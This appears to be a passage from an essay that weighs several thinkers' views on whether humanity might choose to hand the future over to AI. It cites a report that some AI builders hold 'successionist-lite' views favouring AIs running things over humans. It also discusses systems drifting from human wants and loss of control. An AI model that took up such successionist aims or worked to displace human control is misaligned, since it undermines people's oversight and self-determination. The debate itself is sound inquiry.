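Steinhoff's position is the nearest on the left to Kulveit's. He too would allow human beings to become something else, provided that humanity had collectively examined its options and chosen. Neither thinks that being human is sacred, and both emphasize who decides and how. The obstacle that worries Kulveit is systems that drift away from what people want, while Steinhoff worries about the small elite that owns them. These fears are compatible. Addressing only Kulveit's could produce a machine that did exactly what its elite owners asked, and addressing only Steinhoff's could produce a democratic assembly that had lost control of its machine.

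*Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* summarizes the journalist's finding that a smaller group of people building AI has "successionist-lite" views, meaning they are indifferent to AIs running things instead of humans, or would prefer it. She finds this worrying because safety policy is hard to advance when prominent people can't agree that humans should stay in control.

Noonan would say that Kulveit and Steinhoff both concede too much. Even if people became far wiser before voting to hand over the future, they would still be giving up the needs that tie them to one another, and a wise decision to do that is not obviously better than a foolish one. Kulveit could answer that he has no right to tell people much wiser than himself what they may choose. But those people would be wiser partly because of choices made now about which abilities to improve and which attachments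 to outgrow. After two centuries of making itself more intelligent and less needy, humanity might find handover easy to accept, and by then it would be difficult to tell whether this change of view came from discovering something or from losing something.
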